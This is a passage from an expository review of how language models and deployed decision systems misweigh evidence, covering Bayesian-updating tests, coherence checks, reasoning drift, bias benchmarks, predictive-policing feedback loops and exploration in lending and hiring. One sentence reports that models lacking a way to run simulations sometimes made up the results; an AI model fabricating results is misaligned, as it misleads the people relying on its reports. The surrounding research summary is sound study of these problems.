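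If the assistant instead saves the conclusion "Aimas are unsuited to medical jobs", the later session has no record that the conclusion rests on one person. It is likely to follow the note and hire someone else, so the ten successes never happen. This is the hot stove effect, and the written note makes it persist. Even with the tally, the assistant would need to hire an Aima doctor occasionally to find out that the first result was bad luck.

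## What tests of finished models can and cannot show

Outside researchers can question a commercial language model, but they can rarely retrain it or inspect its training data. They can look for misweighted evidence by posing problems with a known correct posterior, or by checking whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. They can also check whether its estimates drift in a predictable direction as it reasons, which works even when nobody knows the right answer.

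### Problems with a known posterior

Estimating the weights a and b in the odds formula requires testing a model on many problems, because it can get a single one right by accident. Suppose the prior is 10% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the correct posterior is 50%. A model that gives both the prior and the evidence half their proper weight also outputs 50%, because the two errors cancel. With a prior of 50% and the same evidence, the correct posterior is 90%, but this model outputs 75%.

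Fitting one weight to the prior and evidence together can hide base-rate neglect. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) pools several models and datasets and reports a single weight of 1.163, which suggests that the models' probabilities are slightly too extreme. But a model that neglects base rates, with a weight of 0.8 on the prior and 1.5 on the evidence, would give nearly the same figure if the prior and evidence varied independently and by equal amounts.

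Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested how models combine reports that may share a source. In each of 2,976 problems, two sources sent three reports each about a hidden fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The reports from one source could be independent, exact copies, or something in between. The prompt included all the numbers needed to calculate the posterior.

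The more one source's reports depend on each other, the less the second and third add to the first. The table shows where three agreeing reports from one source should move a belief that starts at 50%, and where they would move it under the weights fitted to Claude Haiku 5.5's answers:

| Correlation between one source's reports | Correct belief | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 86.5% | 91.8% |
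| 0.3 | 74.1% | 83.7% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 79.4% |
| 1 (copies) | 65.0% | 85.9% |

Haiku treated three copies of a report almost like three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna erred in the opposite direction, updating only about 28% as far as the evidence justified. At a correlation of 0.3, its fitted weight would move the same belief to just 60%. The fits for Haiku and Luna are rough, so their figures describe average tendencies. At the two middle correlations, the weights for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly correct.

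Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna ran without reasoning. That could explain much of the difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning by running the same models both ways. The models had to identify proteins in invented worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. Each model was given the prior and the probabilities behind every experiment. It then repeatedly chose an experiment, received the result and updated its probabilities.

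Without reasoning, five open-weight models each ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program. In a harder version, where the posterior had no simple formula, models identified simulation as the method they needed, but without a way to run one, they sometimes made up the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal program.

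These results are impressive, but the problems are plainly exercises in probability, and they supply every number. A model can solve them by plugging those numbers into Bayes' theorem, so its success reveals little about how it weighs a reference letter or a witness statement. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asks models for probability distributions based on their own knowledge, and finds that more reasoning effort did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration. The models' ranges were also far too narrow to contain the true value as often as they should. Reasoning seems to improve the calculation more reliably than it improves the estimates that go into it.

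An evidence weight measured on one kind of evidence may also not apply to another. The model in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) lowered its confidence more than an ideal Bayesian would after receiving advice against its answer. Someone who had tested only Luna on numerical reports might have expected language models to revise their confidence too little.

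Even the correct posterior can be open to dispute. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan, then 0.51 after reading 25 supporting and 25 opposing facts. The paper's Bayesian update gives 0.74, and the paper concludes that GPT-4o ignored its prior. But if the claim is simply true or false and the facts are equally strong, they cancel out, and the probability should stay at 0.96. The paper's 0.74 is roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.5, which treats the evenly split facts as a second opinion. GPT-4o's answer is too low by either standard, but the error is about twice as large if the correct answer is 0.96.

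### Checking a model's probabilities against one another

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a team will win and a 50% chance that it won't. If it treats those figures as fair prices, someone can sell it a bet that pays $1 if the team wins for 60 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if the team doesn't win for 50 cents. The two bets cost $1.10 and exactly one pays out, so the model loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists whenever stated probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

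Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events. Some models gave different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, or a higher probability to a narrower event than to a broader one that included it. When the team asked the related questions in separate chats, almost every model made each error in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

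A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, so consistency within a chat doesn't mean the underlying estimate is stable. The figures from separate chats are the relevant ones for a company that starts a new chat for every loan application.

Incoherence also has causes that have nothing to do with weighing evidence. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) = 0

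A model that answered 50% to every question would score 0.5 here instead of 0. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that such constant answers would produce deviations like those found in people. Before interpreting such a score, researchers should check that the model's answers vary sensibly from question to question. Passing the test proves little by itself, because coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

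Coherence tests can also examine how a model updates on evidence when the experimenter has no prior or likelihood to supply. *BASIL* asks the model for its prior probability that a claim is true, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. The researcher calculates a posterior from those three answers and compares it with the one the model states.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured similar quantities in base models without asking the models to state numbers. They recorded the probability a model gave to a phrase such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen", with and without a preceding sentence about the speaker's taste in reading. They also put the phrase first and recorded the probability of the sentence about taste, repeating this for each author. Multiplying the prior odds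 between two authors by the ratio of these likelihoods gives the odds the model should reach after the sentence about taste, given its own probabilities.

Ten models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters, updated by between 0.30 and 0.48 times the correct amount, measured in log odds. The study's main measure is the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones, which was higher in larger models. But a model that always updated by half the correct amount would have a perfect correlation, so the ratio of actual to correct updates is a better measure of conservatism, the tendency to update too little.

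Even so, the models may not have been conservative. Imran and colleagues found that the shortfall was greater when the evidence sentences were less probable as text, and they could not explain why. The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so an odd phrase can make the likelihood ratio noisy. Such noise flattens the fitted line, just as noisy reports of people's priors can look like base-rate neglect. Repeating the test with several paraphrases of each sentence would help to distinguish noise from conservatism.

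### Predictable drift during reasoning

As with Denrell's Bayesian learners, a rational reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it might hold later:

P(claim) = sum over possible evidence of P(evidence) × P(claim given that evidence)

Statisticians call this the martingale property. Suppose a model gives a first answer of 70% in many runs, each on a different question, and then reasons further. If it ends at 90% in three-quarters of the runs and at 10% in the rest, the average is still 70%. The model usually became more confident, but that isn't a fault, because the larger drops in the other runs offset the rises. If it ends at 90% in seven-eighths of the runs and at 10% in the rest, the average is 80%. The ten-point rise was predictable, so if the later reasoning is sound, the model should have started at 80%.

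A consistent drift in a model's estimates as it reasons is a fault only if it appears across a whole class of questions that the model could have learned to recognise. Repeating a single question isn't enough to show this. A model asked whether 17 × 23 is more than 390 might reasonably say 50% at first, then reach 100% every time it does the multiplication.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this idea to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since overtaken. The models forecast events, judged opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. A second language model read each stage of the reasoning and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it supported the claim. The martingale score is the slope M in

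change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

When M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with those that start low. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 per step for forum opinions. At 0.103 per step, a belief that began ten points above the balance point would be about 16 points above it after five steps.

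All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the model was prompted to hold on to its first view. That instruction should have made M larger, so it is doubtful that M measures entrenchment in this task. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

The score depends on how a judge reads the text, and models often word their conclusions more firmly than their openings. A judge might rate the opening at 0.6 and the conclusion at 0.7 even if the model's estimate never changed. Two human raters agreed fairly well with the main judge, but they read the same text and could have made the same mistake. Asking the model to give its estimate as a number at each stage would be a useful check.

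Drift also doesn't show whether the first answer or the later reasoning is at fault. If events that the model first rated at 70% happen 80% of the time, the first answer was too cautious and the reasoning improved it. If they happen 70% of the time, the reasoning made the model overconfident. He et al. found that forecasts were less accurate in setups where M was further from zero, which suggests that the reasoning did harm. But the setups differed in other ways that might explain both the lower accuracy and the values of M, and He et al. found no such link for paper reviews.

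The slope, M, does not detect a uniform drift. If a model moves from 70% to 80% on some questions and from 30% to 40% on others, it rises by ten points on both sets, but M is zero. The rise appears only in the constant, so researchers should report both numbers.

### Thirty biases in one benchmark

Most surveys of finished models cover many biases at once. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built the set of management scenarios that Itzhak and colleagues later used in their training experiments. Malberg's team wrote two templates for each of 30 biases, one neutral and one designed to trigger the bias. For each bias, GPT-4o then filled in the details five times for each of 200 management situations, making 30,000 tests. The team checked 300 by hand and found three with potentially serious flaws.

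They gave the tests to 20 models, all now old. Most average scores were in the same direction as human biases, but those for status-quo bias and the disposition effect (selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen) were strongly in the opposite direction. The team measured each model's overall bias by averaging the size of its scores, regardless of direction. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.41 on this measure, while a program that chose answers at random scored 0.54.

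A program that answers at random has no bias, so its signed scores average about zero, but its unsigned scores are high because two random answers usually differ. The unsigned average therefore mixes bias with inconsistency and shouldn't be used to rank models. Giving each model the neutral version twice would show how much its answers vary without any trigger.

Some of the tests also use a doubtful standard. For loss aversion, the model chooses between a certain gain and a coin toss that either wins a larger sum or loses an amount equal to the certain gain. According to the paper, the larger sum is more than twice the certain gain, which makes the gamble more profitable on average. But if the certain gain is $100 and the larger sum is $250, the gamble is worth only $75 on average. The larger sum has to exceed $300 for the gamble to be worth more than the certain gain, and even then, preferring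 the certain gain might reflect ordinary caution about risk rather than loss aversion.

The conservatism test has a different weakness. It presents three arguments for option A and a statement that A is clearly better, then three arguments for option B. A model counts as conservative if it prefers whichever option came first. GPT-4o scored 0.33, although it had apparently abandoned its prior in the lifespan example. The results are compatible because this test supplies the model's first opinion in the prompt, whereas in the lifespan example the opinion came from the model's own knowledge. A preference for the first option could also mean that the model believed the statement or gave early text more weight.

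Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases. The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Interpreting those rates requires knowing how many options each question had, because if only one option is biased, random guessing would select it half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

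### When the fault is in the test

A model may have memorized the answer to a textbook problem. In the best-known one, 15% of a city's taxis are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The correct probability that it was blue is 41%, but many people say 80%. Changing the share of blue taxis to 40% raises the correct answer to 73%, so a model that still answers 41% is repeating a memorized answer. Filbry and colleagues went further by inventing new protein names and probabilities for each world. He and colleagues tested forecasts with questions about events that took place after the models' training data ended.

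Small changes of wording can also shift answers. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half of their tests, and Shao and colleagues varied the sentence used for each report without changing its meaning. The more the answers differ between versions, the less the average can be trusted. Telling the model to be rational is not a dependable substitute for these checks, since models in the mock trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) still departed from Bayesian updating when the prompt told them to follow it.

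The probability a model states may not be the one that guides its choices. Imran and colleagues give a similar warning about the probabilities of phrases. In the bank example, where a missed fraud costs five times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, a model that puts the chance of fraud at 8% should let the payment through. If it blocks the payment, either it is acting on a higher probability or it is weighing the costs differently. A researcher can repeat the decision with different costs, use the point where the model switches to estimate the probability it acts on, and compare that estimate with the stated probability.

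An average across models can hide opposite effects. Shao and colleagues tried grouping the reports by source instead of listing them in order of arrival. At a correlation of 0.3, this reduced the average squared error of the four models by only 0.0012, but it increased Haiku's error by 0.0044 and reduced Luna's by 0.0091. Publishing separate results for each model and type of problem avoids this.

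The difference matters when choosing a remedy. To prevent double counting, the team told the models to use only each source's earliest report. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly. When the reports were independent, their squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points, because they had been right before and were now discarding good evidence. For Haiku, the instruction increased squared error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by the same amount when they were copies.

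Tests borrowed from psychology may fail because models' answers differ from people's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated human experiments with language models and found that 99% of the likelihood ratios calculated from GPT-4o's answers were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the model assigns the evidence a probability of 0% on the assumption that the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior of 100% from any prior above zero, so the test can't show whether the model neglected the prior. Researchers should try the items on the model first and keep those that produce answers well away from 0% and 100%.

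### Looking inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal activity might show whether it represents evidence and then underweights it. *CogBias* (2026) compares this activity on problems with calculable answers, each presented with and without a trigger for a bias. The comparison shows what the trigger changes, but any change to the text alters the activity somewhere, so a difference doesn't prove that the model underweighted the evidence. To prove that, researchers would have to find the correct estimate inside the model, show that the answer departs from it, and make the answer more accurate by strengthening the estimate's influence.

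The flight-booking experiments came fairly close, since one trained copy of Gemma underused what it had learned about the user. But that evidence comes mainly from one small model and one family of tasks.

### Why the answers don't reveal the cause

Haiku's double counting is a consistent error by a clear standard. It might come from human writing in which people mistake repetition for confirmation, or from preference training that rewards agreement with whatever most of the prompt supports. It might also be what any model of its size does when it has to answer without reasoning. Haiku's answers would look the same in each case. Comparing Haiku with Opus can't show which explanation is right, because the two differ in many ways besides what they learned from.

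Testing saved versions of a model from different points in its training provides a little more evidence. Imran and colleagues did this with four models from the Pythia family and found that the models' updates became more coherent as training went on, though the increase was not statistically significant. Even a clear trend would show only that training mattered, since each later version had seen more text of every kind. Imran and colleagues also suggest testing networks with random weights, which would help identify any part of the pattern that is built in.

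Testing whether training caused a bias would require putting the same questions to matched copies of a model that were trained differently. Asking the questions costs little; Shao and colleagues spent less than $100 on all their questions to the four commercial models. The matched copies are much harder to obtain, because only the developers of commercial models can make copies of those models.

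## Evidence from deployed systems that shape their own data

Matched copies are even harder to obtain once a system is in use, because a police force or a lender normally runs only one copy. Deployed systems are still worth studying, because their mistakes affect real people and many learn from records that their own decisions helped to create. Those decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, and the operator trains the next version on those outcomes. Police officers, for example, find offences in the places they patrol.

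### Predictive policing in Oakland

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen so that police can send patrols there. One of the first and best-known products, PredPol, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded incident raises the forecast for that place, and the effect fades with time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the objection that seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it occurs, but police officers are not everywhere.

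*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. In 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Using a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's census data, Lum and Isaac estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm still repeatedly selected the places with the most police records, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

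They then simulated what would happen if patrols found more crime wherever they went. For each day of 2011, they added 20% to the recorded crimes in the targeted places and put the extra crimes into the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts for those places rose further and further above its forecasts for the rest of the city.

The police records are field data, but the rest of the evidence is estimated or simulated. Oakland's police did not send patrols according to these forecasts, and Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure themselves. Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that drug users may not commit their offences at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. That is correct, but the result does depend on patrols adding to the records. If patrols deter enough crime,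 recorded crime in a targeted place could fall instead.

### How an urn preserves an early difference

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop simply enough to allow proofs. An urn contains a ball for each recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day, someone draws a ball to decide which district the only officer patrols, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

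Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and each starts with one ball. If the officer discovers the first crime in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so A gets two-thirds of the patrols. A second discovery there would raise its share to three-quarters. The first three discoveries all come from the same district half of the time, compared with a quarter if the officer chose the district each day by tossing a fair coin.

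District A's share of the balls eventually settles at a value determined by chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In half of all runs, one district therefore ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

If the districts start with unequal records, say six incidents in A and four in B, the difference persists on average:

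| Discovered crimes added | A's expected share if patrols follow the urn | A's expected share if patrols follow a coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 60% | 50.9% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50.1% |

The gap in the counts also grows. After 100 more discoveries, the expected record is 66 incidents to 44, which looks like much stronger evidence of a difference than 6 to 4.

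When crime rates differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. If the two areas start with equal and fairly large records, A's record has to grow about a thousandfold before B gets two-thirds of the patrols, and about 3.5 billionfold before B gets nine-tenths. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or old records are dropped sooner. In a simulation based on Oakland, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, nearly all patrols went to the area with the most crime within 1,000 days. If patrols had been proportional to crime, that area would have received 57% or 61% of them, depending on which area it was paired with.

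Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want each district to get patrols in proportion to its crime. A police force that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible would be right to send every patrol to B, though it would be wrong to conclude from the records that A had no crime.

Reports from the public weaken the loop considerably, because residents can report a crime when no officer is nearby. If reports match the true crime rates, giving them any weight eventually brings two districts with equal crime rates to equal shares of patrols. With half the weight on reports, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest Oakland area 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%, or 66% instead of 61%. These errors are small compared with sending every patrol to that area. But residents of some districts may report less of the crime they experience, and the urn's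 patrol allocation would then reflect that difference too.

### Correcting for where the officers went

The urn model goes wrong because it counts the crimes discovered in each area without adjusting for the number of patrols sent there. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding a share of each area's discoveries equal to its share of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Suppose there are 1,000 patrols, each with a one in ten chance of finding a crime. On average, the 900 patrols in A find 90 crimes and the 100 in B find 10, and the system keeps 9 from each area.

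This discards 82 of the 100 discoveries. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of its district's share of patrols uses all 100 and gives the same balance, since 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both equal 100. Either method works only if both districts get some patrols, because a district that officers never patrol produces no discoveries to keep or weight.

The discarding method also helped when the team ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol itself. Without the method, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct ratio. Discarding made them vary around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. Because the correction changes only the data going into the software, a police force could apply it without access to the code.

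### What happened when police used the forecasts

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial on actual patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, either an algorithm or a human crime analyst chose 20 small target areas, and officers received a map of them without knowing which had made the choice. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third.

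This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did, but weak evidence about the feedback loop. The algorithm used burglaries and car thefts that victims had reported, so officers' own discoveries had less influence on it. The software's and analysts' maps also alternated by day within the same divisions, and crimes recorded on any day could affect later forecasts. A distortion that built up over months could therefore affect days with either map, and comparing those days would miss it.

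The Markup (2021), a news organisation, examined 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American police forces and sheriffs' departments. The most heavily targeted neighbourhoods tended to have larger shares of Black and Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had made a forecast that day. Almost every department refused to disclose how officers had responded to the forecasts. If officers ignored them, the software could not have changed what officers recorded, so these data can't establish that the feedback loop operated.

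*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, did not find the bias specifically against Black neighbourhoods that Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. In the simulation, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than conventional hotspot policing, but it amplified bias faster in most scenarios. A department choosing between the two would need to consider how long it planned to use the system, as well as how the system performed at the start.

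### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Lenders and employers have a harder problem than police forces, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done. Researchers call this selective labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other applications. If it had accepted them all, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%, depending on how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

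A model trained on a lender's past loans can predict defaults well among people like those the lender accepted and still be badly wrong about everyone else. As in the hot stove effect, the lender can discover this only by trying what it has been avoiding, which here means lending to people it would normally reject.

Some lenders have approved applicants they would normally reject. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that an online lender with an approval rate of about 44% accepted every application for three weeks. In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a Nigerian lender approved a random 4% of new applicants regardless of their credit score. That study was about the borrowers' well-being, but the same design would also show how often applicants below the cut-off repay.

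### Exploration in hiring

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used 88,666 applications to a large American company to measure what an employer might gain from exploration. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their CVs, and the company hired only about a tenth of the people they interviewed.

The team trained a model on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. They then simulated two ways of choosing whom to interview from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, updating the model after every 100 applicants. One version picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The other added a bonus for characteristics that were unusual in its training data:

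score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus for unfamiliarity

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Hired if interviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without exploration | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Model with exploration | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The exploring model more than doubled both of the recruiters' figures. It gave far more interviews than the other model to groups that were scarce in the training data, but its estimated hiring rate was five percentage points lower. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants it chose did not trend downward, which suggests that their results did not lead it to lower its estimates of them.

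The hiring rates for the models are estimates because the company had never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' chances of being hired from similar applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. This would overstate the models' success if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't contain. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the team could check for this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The applicants whom strict recruiters chose did no better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters chose, so the recruiters don't seem to have had much useful extra information.

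In another comparison, Li and colleagues used each model to rank only people the company had interviewed, then looked at those whom just one model placed in the top half. The company hired 10.7% of the exploring model's picks and 8.2% of the other model's, a difference the team does not consider significant. The exploring model did about as well as the other on these people, but this doesn't establish that exploration improved predictions.

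Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either model learned during the period. Each could update only on applicants it had chosen and recruiters had also interviewed, which slowed the exploring model's learning. In a further simulation in the working-paper version of *Hiring as Exploration*, applicants' quality changed over time, and exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively. The data on real applicants are therefore good evidence that an employer can explore without losing much, but the evidence for better learning comes from the simulation.

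Being hired is also an imperfect measure of an applicant's quality. The company's managers chose whom to hire, so a model that predicts their choices well may reproduce their prejudices. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a reliable model on job performance instead.

### Whether a distortion in the records is the system's bias

These cases involve real harms, such as extra police attention or a lost chance of a job, but they rarely isolate what the system contributed. Oakland's records were heavily skewed before Lum and Isaac ran any software on them. A model that reproduces that skew has copied it from the records, and only the increase in skew caused by the model's forecasts comes from its own experience. Measuring that increase requires knowing what the records would have looked like without the system.

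Lum and Isaac blame the data rather than the algorithm. They argue that the algorithm learns where police will record crime, so it is "predicting future policing, not future crime". If it predicts policing accurately, it has made no error at its own task. Likewise, a lender's model may be accurate about the people the lender accepts, and whoever applies it to everyone else would be making the mistake.

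The opposing argument is that what the records show depends on how the police collected them, and a good reasoner would allow for this. Suppose area A gets 90% of the patrols and area B gets 10%, and officers discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Consider two hypotheses, that A has twice as much crime as B or that they have equal amounts. The discoveries favour the first hypothesis by about 3 billion to 1 if one assumes that patrols were evenly divided, but favour the second by about 6 to 1 if one allows for the actual split. Ignoring the patrols is therefore a large and systematic error in weighing evidence, even if every record is true.

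The second argument is stronger when people use the output as an estimate of crime, as the name "predictive policing" suggests they should. But the error comes from the system as a whole, including the choice of what data to give it. PredPol's algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, so training could not teach it to account for where police patrol. If a model had the patrol logs and still treated the crimes police discovered as a representative sample of all crime, its inference would be at fault. Giving a model those logs would therefore test its inference, and might also correct the error.

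### What operators would need to record

Most organisations keep the decision and its outcome, which isn't enough to find out whether one has distorted the other. They would also need the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| All the options, and the probability of choosing each | Weighting outcomes to correct for uneven choices |
| Whether staff followed the recommendation | Checking that the system influenced what happened |
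| How each outcome came to light | Separating residents' reports from officers' discoveries |
| Cases with no outcome, and why | Measuring how much the records leave out |
| The model version and the data that trained it | Repeating an old decision with a different history |

Some of this is practical, since officers in the Los Angeles trial used their in-car computers to record when they entered and left each target area.

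Probabilities are useful only if the system sometimes chooses options it would normally pass over. Suppose a lender breaks even when 25% of borrowers default, and it approves 100 applicants chosen at random from those it would have rejected. If 15 of them default, the true rate for the rejected group is probably between 9% and 23%, so the lender has been turning away profitable customers. Random choices are easier to justify for small loans than for police stops, where the people stopped gain nothing. A police force could instead vary where officers patrol, without asking them to stop more people.

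To find out whether feedback causes a distortion, the operator would have to separate its effect from that of the original training records. A police force could start with two copies of one model and randomly assign districts to them. It would retrain one copy on its districts' raw records and the other on records corrected for how heavily police patrolled each area, then compare both copies' predictions with a survey of crime victims after a year or more. If the two were equally skewed from the start and stayed that way, the original records would be the likely cause. If only the first copy drifted further from the survey, the feedback would be responsible.

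Operators need similar records for an assistant that saves notes about its own decisions, since stored logs changed models' choices in laboratory experiments. To measure how much the notes change decisions in a live product, the operator could rerun a sample of past decisions without the notes, or with notes from another copy of the assistant that had different early results. To find out whether the notes make decisions worse, the operator would again have to try some of the options the assistant had advised against in its notes.

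## How acquired machine biases differ from human ones

An operator can study what causes an AI assistant's bias by rerunning a decision with notes from another copy of the assistant. Psychologists can't give a loan officer a colleague's memories and have her decide the same case again, so they have had to find other ways to study the causes of human bias. Their explanations can be useful for understanding machine bias if researchers compare the causes of mistakes, because a person and a model may make the same mistake for different reasons and need different remedies.

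### Four explanations of human bias

The best-known explanation of human biases is that people use shortcuts. According to Fabi and Hagendorff's summary, Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1974 that people reduce hard judgements under uncertainty to a few simple operations, which can go wrong. For example, people overestimate the probability of an event if examples of it come to mind easily. Language models also seem to use shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. The models that misweighed sequences of coin tosses did much better once they wrote down the counts, so they could use a better method. But a model's shortcuts may differ from a person's, in that it may be swayed by how often its training text mentions something rather than by a vivid memory.

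A second explanation, associated with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, is that these shortcuts make sensible use of limited resources. Following Griffiths, Fabi and Hagendorff list three human limits: little time and therefore little data, limited computing power, and no way to transfer information directly between brains. If this explanation is right, relaxing a limit should reduce the bias, as happened in Dasgupta's urn experiments when the network grew from two hidden units to eight. But in the hiring game with four invented villages, newer and larger models sorted the villages more strongly than their predecessors, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the sorting.

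The third explanation, biased samples of experience, carries over most directly to machines because it concerns the data. The hot stove effect, for example, can mislead a human lender as easily as a program.

The fourth difference is motivation. People may believe what reflects well on them or their group, or what justifies the existing social order. Training can reward a model for agreeable answers, but that doesn't show that the model wants a claim to be true. A model can copy the effects of human motives without having those motives. For example, Hu and colleagues made models more hostile to outsiders by training them on partisan posts. One remedy for human prejudice is to give rival groups a shared identity. If a model has only copied the prejudice, changing its training text is a more obvious first step.

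### People who came to favour one of four equal groups

The hiring game was first run with people, in a simpler version than the models played. Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had people start a small business in an invented city and choose helpers from four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, participants picked one person and earned a cent if that person helped. In the main condition, members of every group helped 90% of the time. Afterwards, participants estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help.

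Bai et al. first showed that a sound learner can end up favouring one group. Their simulated learner starts with no idea of the success rates and updates by Bayes' theorem, so its estimate for a group is

(successes + 1) / (meetings + 2)

The learner estimates its chance of success with a group at 50% before any meetings, 67% after one success and 75% after two. Its probability of choosing a group equals the probability, given its experience so far, that the group is the best one, a method called Thompson sampling. After one success with a group, it has a 40% chance of choosing that group again and a 20% chance of choosing each of the others. After ten successes in a row, the chance of choosing it again is 79%. The learner loses nothing by staying, since the other groups are no better, but it never finds out that they are just as good.

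People behaved similarly. In the first experiment, which had 399 participants across eight conditions, those who chose their own helpers met their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite five times. They estimated the groups' success rates at 86%, 67%, 57% and 42%. The second experiment, with 2,005 participants, tested whether the sample or the act of choosing was responsible for these differences. Some people chose for themselves, while others watched a replay of another participant's choices and results. A third condition replayed the choices but shuffled the order of the results, and in a fourth the program assigned ten meetings with each group.

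| Condition | Estimates, from the most to the least favoured group |
| --- | --- |
| Chose for themselves | 84%, 72%, 62%, 52% |
| Watched someone else's choices and results | 89%, 75%, 65%, 54% |
| Watched the choices with the results shuffled | 91%, 79%, 70%, 59% |
| Met all groups equally often | 90%, 84%, 77%, 68% |

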